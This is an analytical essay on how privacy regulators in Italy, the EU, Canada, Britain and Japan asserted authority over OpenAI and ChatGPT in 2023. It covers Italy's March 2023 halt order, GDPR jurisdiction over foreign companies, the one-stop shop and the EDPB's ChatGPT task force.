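# How national regulators gained leverage over foreign AI developers in 2023

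## ChatGPT, OpenAI and the privacy regulators in early 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an American company based in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies in ordinary prose to whatever a person types. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the company to temporarily stop using the personal data of people in Italy. By early June regulators in Canada, France and Spain had opened investigations, Britain's had published a list of questions for developers, and Japan's had sent OpenAI a formal warning. None of them had an AI statute, so they applied existing privacy laws, which covered any organisation handling information about people, to a company based in another country.

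### From research preview to paid service

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would show the company the system's strengths and weaknesses, but the public treated it as a product. ChatGPT drew a million users within days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT pay subscription for $20 a month*, and heavy use regularly overloaded it. In January 2023 OpenAI signed an investment deal with Microsoft, reportedly worth $10 billion. On 1 February it announced a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, and on 10 February it opened the subscription to customers outside the United States, according to a footnote to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023). In March paying users got access to a stronger model, GPT-4, while the free version kept GPT-3.5.

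GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022, so OpenAI had gathered and used most of the text behind it months before any regulator had heard of ChatGPT. The company later relied on this timing in its defence, telling the Garante that it had never planned a major consumer service and that European law began to apply to it only when people in the European Union started using the chatbot.

### How personal data enter a language model

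A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that capture how words and pieces of words ("tokens") tend to follow one another. Four Canadian privacy authorities investigated how OpenAI set its models' weights and published their findings in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026). OpenAI declined their request to examine its systems, so their account of the training relies largely on the company's explanations.

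Personal data come in at three points. The biggest is pre-training, in which the developer has the model guess each next token in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The guesses are close to random at first and become good over millions of sentences, as the training process adjusts the model's weights after each one. More than 99% of the pre-training text came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, according to OpenAI's reply to Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, summarised in the authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended its inquiry. OpenAI bought licences for the rest or produced it in-house.

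OpenAI filtered hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that compile personal details out of its training data, but plenty of information about real people remained. The Canadian authorities concluded that the training sets for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 necessarily included medical information, people's opinions on sensitive subjects and information about children. Website owners could not yet opt out of collection by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, because the company launched it only in August 2023, after collecting most of the public text for both models.

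OpenAI calls the personal information in its training data incidental. The Canadian authorities rejected that description, though they accepted that the company does not set out to collect only personal information. They seem to be right, because OpenAI also told them that its models need some of this information. It said that removing all of it was neither feasible nor desirable, since a model has to learn how names and personal details fit into a sentence.

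Personal data can also enter the model during fine-tuning. Human trainers write examples of good replies, then rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the higher-ranked ones. Users' chats are also used at this stage, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) stated that ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations people have with it. These chats may include details about the user's own health or about a colleague who has never used ChatGPT.

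In early 2023, ChatGPT wrote replies one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far, so a fluent answer about a real person could be false. OpenAI admitted at launch that the system sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers. Under data protection law, a false statement about an identifiable person is inaccurate personal data, and that person has a right to have it corrected. But the model had no separate record of each person to look up or correct, only weights. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects errors through further fine-tuning where it can, and otherwise keeps information about that person out of the answers.

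The Garante distinguished between two affected groups, users and non-users. Users had signed up for ChatGPT, while non-users had no dealings with OpenAI but had old forum posts or news coverage of them in the training text. The privacy policy in force in March 2023, which was only in English, did not mention this.

### The data breach of 20 March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that exposed a bug in redis-py, an open-source library ChatGPT used to fetch stored user information. Users' requests shared a pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next user of that connection could receive someone else's data.

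The bug mostly showed users the titles of strangers' chats in place of their own. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, they may also have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. For 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed their name, email and payment addresses, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of their card number. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug the same day and said it believed that very few people's data had reached someone else.

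On 23 March OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish Data Protection Commission, with a breakdown of possible victims by EU country. The next day it wrote to everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy. It had reported to the Irish authority because it was about to set up its European subsidiary in Ireland, and it said it had assumed in good faith that the authority would pass the report on. OpenAI met the 72-hour limit that European law sets for notifying the competent authority, but no report reached Italy's Garante, which learned of the breach from the press and later charged the company with failing to report it.

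The breach was small, but it drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT. The regulator's order of 30 March dealt with larger issues: what OpenAI told people, its legal grounds for training on their data, the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any check on children's ages.

### Why privacy regulators moved first

Few other authorities were in a position to act on ChatGPT in early 2023. The EU's planned regulation on artificial intelligence was still a draft when France's data protection authority, the CNIL, set out its plans in *Artificial intelligence* (2023) on 16 May. Privacy law was already in force, and it applies to the use of personal data whatever the technology. Stephen Almond, a director at Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made this point to developers on 3 April in *Generative AI* (Almond, 2023), adding that the law still applies when the information comes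 from publicly accessible sources. The ICO returned to the point in June in *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023).

Anyone could also complain to a privacy regulator, which had the staff and legal powers to follow up. On 4 April, Canada's federal commissioner announced an investigation prompted by a single complaint, which alleged that OpenAI had used personal information without consent (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT*, 2023). Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *OPC to investigate ChatGPT jointly with provincial privacy authorities*, 2023). France's regulator had two complaints on 5 April and five by 13 April, one of them from a member of parliament (Blocman, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, 2023). On 1 June, Japan's Personal Information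 Protection Commission sent OpenAI a notice about collecting sensitive information for training. It used Article 147 of the country's privacy act, an ordinary provision that lets it give guidance to businesses (*The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform*, a newsletter by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, 2023).

Within days of the Italian order, the French, Irish and German privacy regulators approached the Garante to seek a common position, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). But because OpenAI had no office in the EU, the rule that would have given the case to a single national regulator did not apply, and each country's regulator could act alone.

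It was fairly clear that the law applied, but much less clear what it required of a company that trains on a large part of the public web. The CNIL acknowledged that many organisations had told it the requirements were unclear. Regulators were asking OpenAI to meet standards that nobody had yet worked out for this kind of product.

### The legal terms

Most of the European argument depends on a few terms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. *Personal data* means any information about an identifiable person, including what that person has posted in public. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it has the main legal duties. It must tell people what it is doing with their data, collect no more than it needs and answer their requests. The Garante addressed its order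 to OpenAI as controller (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*).

A controller also needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data, and must choose it before using the data. The grounds are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. Most of these do not fit web text. OpenAI has no contract with the author of a ten-year-old blog comment, for example. Consent would require asking every person mentioned in the text, most of whom OpenAI could not identify.

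That leaves *legitimate interest*, the ground on which OpenAI relies for training. It requires no permission. The company must have a genuine interest and a real need for the data, and must weigh both against the rights of the people concerned. (This is a European solution. Canada's privacy statutes start from consent, which is why the complaint there took the form it did.)

In exchange, people get the *right to object* under Article 21 of the GDPR. A person can object at any time, on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override that person's interests. The right is absolute against direct marketing, as the Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* explains, but not against training, and OpenAI tells people that it may decline a request where it has a lawful reason. An opt-out,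 such as a setting that keeps a user's chats out of training, is simpler because the user doesn't have to give a reason. With either, a company can leave someone's data out of the next training run, but the finished model's weights already reflect it.

### What counts as leverage

Leverage here means the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise have done, or would not have done as soon.

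The test is hard to apply because OpenAI was already moving on some of the points the regulators raised. By its own account, it began work with outside lawyers on documenting its legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, had a first draft on 24 February and mentioned legitimate interests in its privacy policy from 14 March. The Italian order cannot have caused these steps, because it came after them. The regulator's influence on age checks is less clear. OpenAI wrote on 5 April that it was "looking into verification options", but the Garante had already objected to the lack of any. A judgement of leverage depends on questions such as whether the company would have introduced age checks anyway, and when.

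Leverage also differs from legal power. Canada's federal privacy commissioner can only make recommendations, but a company may still follow them. A company that receives a large fine from another regulator may pay or appeal and carry on as before.

### Who acted when

Governments kept track of one another's responses. *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, surveys the first month of foreign privacy authorities' responses to ChatGPT, including a South Korean inquiry that got little notice elsewhere.

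| Date (2023) | Authority | Step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 March | Garante, Italy | Orders a temporary halt to the use of data of people in Italy; opens an inquiry | Liguori and Foco |
| 3 April | ICO, Britain | Publishes eight questions for developers and users of generative AI | Almond |
| 4 April | Federal Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Opens an investigation after a complaint | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
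| 11 April | Garante, Italy | Sets conditions for suspending the halt | Garante |
| 13 April | CNIL, France | Opens a procedure on five complaints | Blocman |
| 13 April | Data protection agency, Spain | Opens an investigation on its own initiative | Blocman |
| 13 April | European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national authorities | Sets up a ChatGPT task force | Blocman |
| 18 April (press report) | Privacy regulator, South Korea | Contacts OpenAI to check for violations | Japan's Cabinet Office |
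| 28 April | Garante, Italy | Lifts the halt; the inquiry continues | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| 25 May | Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta | Join the Canadian investigation | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| 1 June | Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan | Sends OpenAI a notice on sensitive data | Atsumi & Sakai |

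## Establishing authority over a company with no local office

On 30 March 2023 OpenAI had no office in Italy or anywhere else in the European Union. To give the company orders, the Garante needed one rule that extended European law to a service run from San Francisco and another that let an Italian regulator apply it. OpenAI contested both points when the Garante later moved to fine it.

### How the GDPR reaches companies abroad

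If a company has an establishment in the EU, such as a branch or subsidiary, Article 3 of the GDPR covers the data it uses in connection with that establishment, wherever its computers are. If it has none, Article 3(2) still covers its use of data about people in the EU, whatever their nationality. That use must relate either to offering them goods or services, whether or not they pay (point (a)), or to monitoring their behaviour in the EU (point (b)).

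It can be difficult to tell whether a foreign company is "offering" a service to people in the EU. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company does not meet this test merely because its website is accessible from the EU or uses the ordinary language of its home country. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told regulators to look for signs that a company intended to serve people in the EU. It drew on *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, a 2010 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on when a trader's website is directed at customers in another country. The signs include international business, mentions of the EU or one of its countries in connection with the service, advertising aimed at the public there, and prices in a local currency.

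### The research preview argument

In its written defence of March 2024, OpenAI said that before 30 November 2022 it had offered nothing to people in the EU and had not monitored them. It argued that the GDPR therefore did not cover collecting text for its early models or training them in the United States. It also denied that the law applied on launch day, saying that people in the EU had only later discovered its research preview and begun using it as a service. At a hearing in April, its representatives added that Italy had not been a target country and that the interface was only in English.

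The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali rejected the argument about launch day in its decision of November 2024. It reasoned that an offer is something a company does, so it does not matter when the public discovers the service. Because the service was online, free and easy to use, the Garante inferred that OpenAI intended to serve the whole world. It also noted that OpenAI had begun documenting its legitimate interest six weeks after launch. It concluded that the GDPR applied from 30 November 2022.

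The conclusion seems right, but the reasons given for it are weak. Many free, easy-to-use websites are not aimed at Europeans, and legal work in January does little to show what a company intended in November. OpenAI's refusal of accounts from some countries, including China and Russia, is better evidence, because it shows that accepting users in Italy was a choice. OpenAI was also selling subscriptions abroad within three months of launch. By the time of the Italian order, it could hardly dispute the conclusion, since it had just warned hundreds of people in Italy about the leak of subscribers' details.

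The exact date on which OpenAI's duties began still mattered, because the company finished the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment on 24 February 2023. That was late if the duties began at launch, but perhaps not if they began at some less definite point afterwards.

The Garante also avoided the harder question of whether European law covers an American company that copies European web pages before it has any European service. In its January 2024 charges, the authority wrote that OpenAI should have chosen a legal basis by launch at the latest, and reasonably earlier. Its final decision dated the violation to launch day, so it never had to rule on the earlier collection. OpenAI took its objection to court, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had competence over the case, without deciding when the GDPR had begun to apply.

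### The British, Canadian and Japanese rules

Article 3(2)(a) of the UK GDPR, Britain's own version of the law, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the United Kingdom, whether or not those people pay. Britain no longer takes part in the EU's system of lead authorities, so the ICO can deal with OpenAI directly, whatever offices the company has in Dublin.

The limits of this reach can take years to settle. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition searches of photographs it copied from the web. In 2022 the ICO fined it about £7.5 million, relying on the rule about monitoring. A tribunal held in October 2023 that the case fell outside the law because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the ICO did have jurisdiction.

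Canada's federal privacy statute has no clause on companies abroad, so courts ask whether there is a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In 2007 the Federal Court ruled that the federal privacy commissioner could investigate Accusearch, a Wyoming data broker, after the commissioner had declined for lack of jurisdiction. In 2017 the court applied the test to Globe24h, a Romanian site that republished Canadian court decisions naming people. It considered where the site's audience was, where its content came from, and where the operator and its server were. On these factors, ChatGPT has an American operator, but it also has a Canadian audience and was trained on a good deal of text about Canadians.

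Article 171 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies to foreign businesses that handle information about people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services there. Until April 2022, the Personal Information Protection Commission could do little more than advise such businesses and make recommendations. It can now also demand reports, issue orders, and publicly name businesses that disobey. When it wrote to OpenAI in June 2023, it chose the milder option of giving guidance.

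A chatbot with registered users in each country should satisfy all of these tests. That largely settled the question of authority in Britain, Canada and Japan, because each had a national regulator with no higher regulator above it. The EU also has rules on which of its regulators may act.

### How the one-stop shop works

Google, Apple and Meta have users in every EU country and could in principle face a separate investigation in each. The *one-stop shop* prevents this by giving a company with an establishment in the EU one lead authority for cross-border cases. The procedure runs as follows:

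1. An authority receives a complaint or notices a problem, and checks whether the company's use of data is cross-border, meaning that it involves establishments in several EU countries or substantially affects people in more than one.
2. It identifies the company's main establishment in the EU, or its only one. The main establishment is normally the European headquarters, unless another European office takes the decisions about personal data.
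3. The authority of that country becomes the lead authority and the company's sole point of contact. The others pass their complaints to it.
4. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents the case affects. They have four weeks to object.
5. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision, and the lead authority must adopt its final decision within a month.

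The EDPB reached the last of these steps in a case about Meta on 13 April 2023, at the meeting where it also discussed ChatGPT. Ireland's authority had drafted a decision on Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and other authorities had objected. According to EDPB (2023), the dispute was about whether the Irish decision must include a fine, an order to comply or both. In May the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion.

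There are a few exceptions. A national authority can handle a case that affects only its own residents or only a local office. It can also take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people, or act if the lead authority declines the case. In ordinary cross-border cases, though, a regulator in Rome or Madrid has to wait for the lead authority and try to influence its draft decision.

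### Why every European regulator could act against OpenAI

When a company has no establishment in the EU, no national authority can take the lead. Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each authority then exercises its powers on its own territory. OpenAI therefore had to answer to the authorities of all 27 member states, and any of them could investigate it, order it to stop or fine it without asking the others. At the hearing in Rome, the company said it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had faced requests from many authorities within a very short time.

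OpenAI wrongly reported the March data breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission as if that authority were already in the lead. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma that its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, was incorporated on 24 March 2023, the day after the report. The Garante added that registering a new company would not have been enough. It cited a 2019 EDPB opinion that an establishment must be a real operation with lasting aims, not a mere bureaucratic act. In the Garante's view, OpenAI should have notified every European authority whose residents the breach affected.

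OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*. Its legal position changed on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. From that day the subsidiary was also the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. Some accounts, including the Irish law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, date the subsidiary itself to February 2024, but that is the date of the recognition.

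Every EU regulator could act alone from 30 November 2022 to 15 February 2024, a little over fourteen months. The Garante issued its halt order, set its conditions and brought its formal charges during that period, but adopted its fine almost nine months after the period ended. It argued that it could still punish violations completed before 15 February 2024 and passed only the continuing ones to Ireland, a distinction the Rome court rejected.

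OpenAI probably made the Irish arrangement partly to reduce the number of regulators it faced. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* gave this interpretation and compared the move with those of Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok. The move offered little escape from enforcement, given what Meta had just had to pay in Ireland, and a company may want an Irish office for ordinary commercial reasons. But it did prevent another surprise order from a national regulator acting alone, except in an emergency.

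Other authorities then began to hand over their files. The Dutch authority, for example, received a complaint about OpenAI on 4 October 2023, when it could still have acted on the complaint itself. It sent the complaint to Dublin on 2 April 2024, and Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded the outcome on 9 May 2025 under the EDPB's guidelines on amicable settlements.

noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, challenged the transfer of power in spring 2024 by bringing a complaint against the American company, OpenAI OpCo, and asking Austria's authority not to apply the one-stop shop. According to noyb's case file, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority tried conciliation and said it would send the case to Ireland if that failed.

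Noyb has a serious argument. On 13 February 2024, two days before the Irish recognition, the EDPB adopted an opinion that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how to use the data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If managers outside the EU decide, the one-stop shop should not apply. It is far from obvious that staff in Dublin decide how OpenAI trains its models. The Rome court did not address this and treated OpenAI Ireland as the company's only establishment in the EU.

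### The ChatGPT task force

During the fourteen months, each regulator had to choose between acting alone, as Italy had, and working with the others. Acting alone was faster. The Garante's president signed the halt order ten days after the breach, under an emergency procedure and without consulting other countries. Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) called the order a "unilateral move" and reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow. But regulators acting separately might make conflicting demands of the same company, or the company might leave some countries and stay in others.

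On 13 April 2023, after an update from the Italian authority, the EDPB's members agreed to set up a task force to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement against OpenAI. Membership was voluntary, and the secretariat was to gather participants from the authorities "interested in joining", according to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). The members also agreed to have one of the Board's expert groups work on generative AI more broadly.

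The task force had no powers over OpenAI. Only the national authorities could demand documents, issue orders or impose fines. The EDPB could not settle a disagreement between them, as it had for Meta that day, because OpenAI had no lead authority to issue a draft decision that the others could object to. One regulator could ban ChatGPT while another did nothing, and both would be acting lawfully.

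The task force's mandate was loosely defined until 16 January 2024, when the EDPB gave it three jobs, set out in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate their public statements, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. They also wrote a common questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

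The EDPB published the report on 24 May 2024. It contains preliminary views for the period from November 2022 to February 2024 and no finding that OpenAI had broken the law. Reuters reported that the members described these views as a "common denominator" among the national authorities. Each authority remained free to reach its own conclusions, according to *Facial recognition at airports*, the EDPB's announcement of that week's meeting.

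The central question was whether a company may train on text copied from the web without consent, and the task force did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis. It considered the collection and preparation of training text separately from the use of people's chats. For collected text, it wrote that safeguards could tip the balance in a company's favour. A developer could define precisely what it collects, exclude some kinds of data or sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. The task force accepted that nobody can examine every item in so much text, but OpenAI would have to prove that its measures work.

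The task force was stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions. European law normally forbids its use, with an exception for information that a person has "manifestly" made public. The task force wrote that public access alone does not show that the person intended to make the information public. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European 'ChatGPT Taskforce'* (2024), a note by a group of British barristers, read the report as opening a route for AI companies to operate within the GDPR, rather than declaring that web scraping had no adequate legal basis. That reading seems fair. The participating authorities did not have to choose between letting ChatGPT run and declaring its training data illegal, and it is doubtful that they could have agreed to declare it illegal.

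The task force was less accommodating on accuracy. It accepted that ChatGPT is not meant to supply correct facts, but said users are likely to take its answers as factual, including answers about real people. OpenAI should therefore tell them plainly that the system works with probabilities and may make things up. The task force wrote that such warnings help with transparency but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". It did not say what would be sufficient.

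The members also said that a company may not use its terms to shift its legal responsibility onto users, for example by making them answerable for personal data they type into the chatbot. It must tell users if it will train on their chats. It need not notify every person mentioned in text from the web if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided it meets the conditions for that exemption. People must also be able to exercise their rights in practice. OpenAI steered people towards having data erased because correcting it was technically difficult, and the members asked it to keep improving how people could make such requests.

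Other companies could use these views as a checklist, as William Fry suggested, and the questionnaire helped small authorities ask OpenAI informed questions. But the task force came late as a way to make the company change anything. Its report appeared more than a year after the Italian order and three months after Ireland had taken the lead, when authorities had already begun to send their cases there. In February 2025 the EDPB extended the task force's remit to enforcing data protection law on AI generally and decided to set up a quick response team for urgent matters.

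### What legal reach does not supply

The GDPR can apply to a company in San Francisco, but European regulators have no officers there and cannot search the company's premises or seize its money. No treaty obliges American courts to collect European data protection fines. These courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines. British, Canadian and Japanese regulators have the same difficulty.

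Article 27 of the GDPR partly addresses this problem. A company subject to the law but without an establishment in the EU must normally appoint a representative there, to whom regulators can send letters and orders. But under the EDPB's guidelines, the representative is not liable in the company's place, so a regulator cannot collect the company's fine from the representative.

Clearview AI shows what can happen when a company refuses to cooperate. France's CNIL fined it €20 million in October 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France. When Clearview did not show that it had complied, the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million in spring 2023. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024, complaining that earlier fines elsewhere did not seem to have changed its conduct, and was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally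 liable. These decisions all applied the GDPR, the same law that the Garante applied to OpenAI.

Clearview had no European business worth protecting, but OpenAI had a fast-growing user base in Europe, had begun to charge for subscriptions and was setting up a subsidiary in Dublin, where it would have to deal with European regulators for years. OpenAI told the Garante that its revenue so far had been small and had started only with ChatGPT Plus, so a fine based on past Italian earnings would not have been much of a threat in March 2023. Future access to Italian users was probably worth far more to the company, and the Garante could put that at risk without the help of an American court.

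## Ordering an immediate halt in Italy

Pasquale Stanzione, president of the Garante, signed order no. 112 on 30 March 2023. The order, little more than a page long, required OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. By the next evening, people there could no longer open ChatGPT. The Garante had not told OpenAI to close the service, but its demand was in some ways much larger.

### What the Garante ordered

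Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR allows a regulator to impose a temporary or definitive limitation on the use of personal data, up to a complete ban. The Garante chose a temporary limitation, to last while it investigated. Its reasons appear in an English translation of the order, Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023). The authority had noted press coverage of ChatGPT, carried out a check of its own and found four faults:

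- OpenAI gave no information about its use of personal data, either to users or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data and training its models on them.
- ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was using inaccurate personal data.
- It did not check users' ages. Its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing kept out younger children, who could receive answers unsuitable for their stage of development.

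The Garante concluded that OpenAI was breaching five articles of the GDPR: 5 (general principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (data protection by design). The halt covered everyone in Italy, including adults. The Garante explained that OpenAI had no means of checking ages, and that the violations as a whole justified the wider scope in any case.

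The order does not mention the data breach of 20 March, but the press release of 31 March does. The news agency AGI reported on the release the same day in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

The halt took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. The company then had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and offer any defence, and 60 days to appeal to a court. Defying the halt was punishable by an administrative fine and, under Italian law, three months to two years in prison, though managers in California were unlikely to be imprisoned.

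The Garante's four-member board normally makes such decisions. Article 5(8) of the authority's internal rules lets the president act alone when a case is too urgent to wait for the board to meet, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next available meeting, within 30 days. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian daily, called the measure exceptional, but according to Garante Privacy, the president had used the same procedure eight weeks earlier against Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The board ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April.

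### What OpenAI did

OpenAI cut off connections from Italy on the evening of 31 March and began refunding subscribers, as Giovannelli reported in *Chi è il Davide che ci sta difendendo da Golia* (2023). Giovannelli, a journalist who had used ChatGPT that morning, was unhappy to lose it but cast the regulator as David against Goliath. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company deferred to the Italian government but believed it was following all privacy laws.

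Italian commentators disagreed about whether the Garante had demanded the geoblock. Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, argued that the order limited the use of data and did not block the service, while Il Foglio's article argued that the order in practice made ChatGPT inaccessible from Italy. Azzollini was right about the wording, but the order still had the effect Il Foglio described, because a chatbot cannot answer people without handling their account details and whatever they type. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully have kept the service open to Italian users even for a day.

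The geoblock also did much less than the order required. The Garante's halt covered both users and other people whose data the service used. After 31 March, however, someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan, and the models' weights still reflected whatever they had learned from Italian web pages. To comply in full, OpenAI would have had to remove everything about people in Italy from its models, which it had no way of doing, or switch the models off worldwide.

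The Garante seems to have accepted less than its order required. Its press release, reproduced in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023), began by announcing a stop to ChatGPT until it respected privacy law, and described the halt as covering the data of Italian users, leaving out non-users. When the board returned to the case on 11 April, it did not object that the geoblock fell short of the order. Both sides thus came to treat the halt as a ban on a service, which OpenAI could carry out in an evening and reverse just as quickly.

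### The milder instruments

The Garante could have started with a milder measure. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator demand information, warn a company that a planned use of data is likely to break the law, reprimand it for a use that already has, or order it to comply by a set date. All of these were realistic options except the warning, which would have suited ChatGPT badly because the service had already been running for four months.

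The Garante did not send an information request until 4 April, five days after the halt. It asked how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13 and what had happened in the breach. The company replied on 19 May, 45 days later. It also took 45 days to answer a further request, sent on 6 October.

OpenAI responded to the halt much faster. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the company emailed on Monday 3 April to offer a meeting, its top managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and it wrote on 6 and 7 April to promise cooperation and ask the Garante to lift the halt. The comparison somewhat overstates the halt's effect, since offering a meeting is easier than answering detailed technical questions, and OpenAI had less reason to hurry its written answers once the two sides were talking. But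 an information request alone would probably have left ChatGPT running unchanged into the middle of May.

An order with a deadline was a more plausible alternative to the immediate halt, because the Garante itself adopted one on 11 April. The board gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet the first seven of nine conditions and agreed to suspend the halt once it had. OpenAI reported on 28 April, 17 days after the order, that it had met them. The Garante could have issued similar demands on 30 March and left the service open in the meantime.

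The Garante could have given OpenAI a deadline of a week or two, with a halt to follow if the company ignored it. This would have tested OpenAI's willingness to cooperate with less disruption to Italian users. The argument for an immediate halt is that on 30 March the Garante had no sign that OpenAI would cooperate. The company had no office in the EU, and the regulator had learned of the breach from the newspapers. On 11 April the board wrote that it could reconsider the halt because of the information it had received and the company's willingness to take concrete measures. This is a reasonable explanation for softening the measure, but it doesn't show that the Garante needed to begin with the harshest one.

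### The dispute over urgency and proportionality

The order is weakest on urgency. The Garante quoted the rule that lets its president act alone and declared that the case met the conditions, but did not explain why the matter could not wait or why the board's four members could not meet in time. Antonio (2023), a contributor to a mailing list on internet policy at Turin's Politecnico, made this objection three days later and guessed that the real reason was the data breach, which the Garante had mentioned only to the press. On the same list, the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli called the decision formally unimpeachable and invited privacy lawyers to disagree (Nardelli (2023), in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*).

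Nardelli was probably right about the form, since the rules allowed the president to act and the board ratified the order well within the 30 days. But the objection about reasons is a good one. Neither the breach nor the training data can explain the urgency, because OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days earlier and had collected most of the data long before. Of the four grounds, only the ongoing risk to children obviously justified acting quickly, but the Garante did not make that argument.

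Another defence is that ChatGPT was spreading rapidly. Stanzione's annual address to parliament, *Relazione del Presidente Pasquale Stanzione 2023*, called 2023 the year of AI's mass diffusion and acknowledged that the law inevitably lags behind technology. If a regulator waits for a full inquiry into a product growing that fast, most of the people it wanted to protect may already be using it. This would justify acting early, but it could apply to almost any successful online service, so it is a weak justification for skipping a board meeting.

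The Garante also issued the order before hearing from OpenAI, and invited the company's explanations afterwards, within the 20 days. This mattered little for the finding on age checks, which anyone could confirm by opening an account, but more for two other findings that went further than the evidence.

The order incorrectly stated that OpenAI gave users no information. The company had a privacy policy, updated on 14 March. In its 2024 decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali described the policy's serious faults more exactly. The policy was only in English, did not cover non-users, was hard to find before registering and did not explain that OpenAI trained its models on users' chats.

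The other was the unqualified statement that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for training. The regulator could not check this from outside, because a company may have unpublished documents. OpenAI already had its February draft on legitimate interest. When the Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, it made the narrower claim that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before it began using the data. A hearing would have produced the draft, but the draft might not have helped the company much. By OpenAI's own account, it covered training on ChatGPT conversations, not the far larger quantity of text from the web.

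Critics of the halt also called it disproportionate. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the Italian legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio listed the measure's effectiveness and proportionality among the main questions in the case, along with the protection of children and the lack of European coordination. In its order, the Garante answered that the halt was provisional and that, without age checks, it could not separate children's data from adults'. After the video meeting on 5 April, it added that it did not intend to slow the development of AI.

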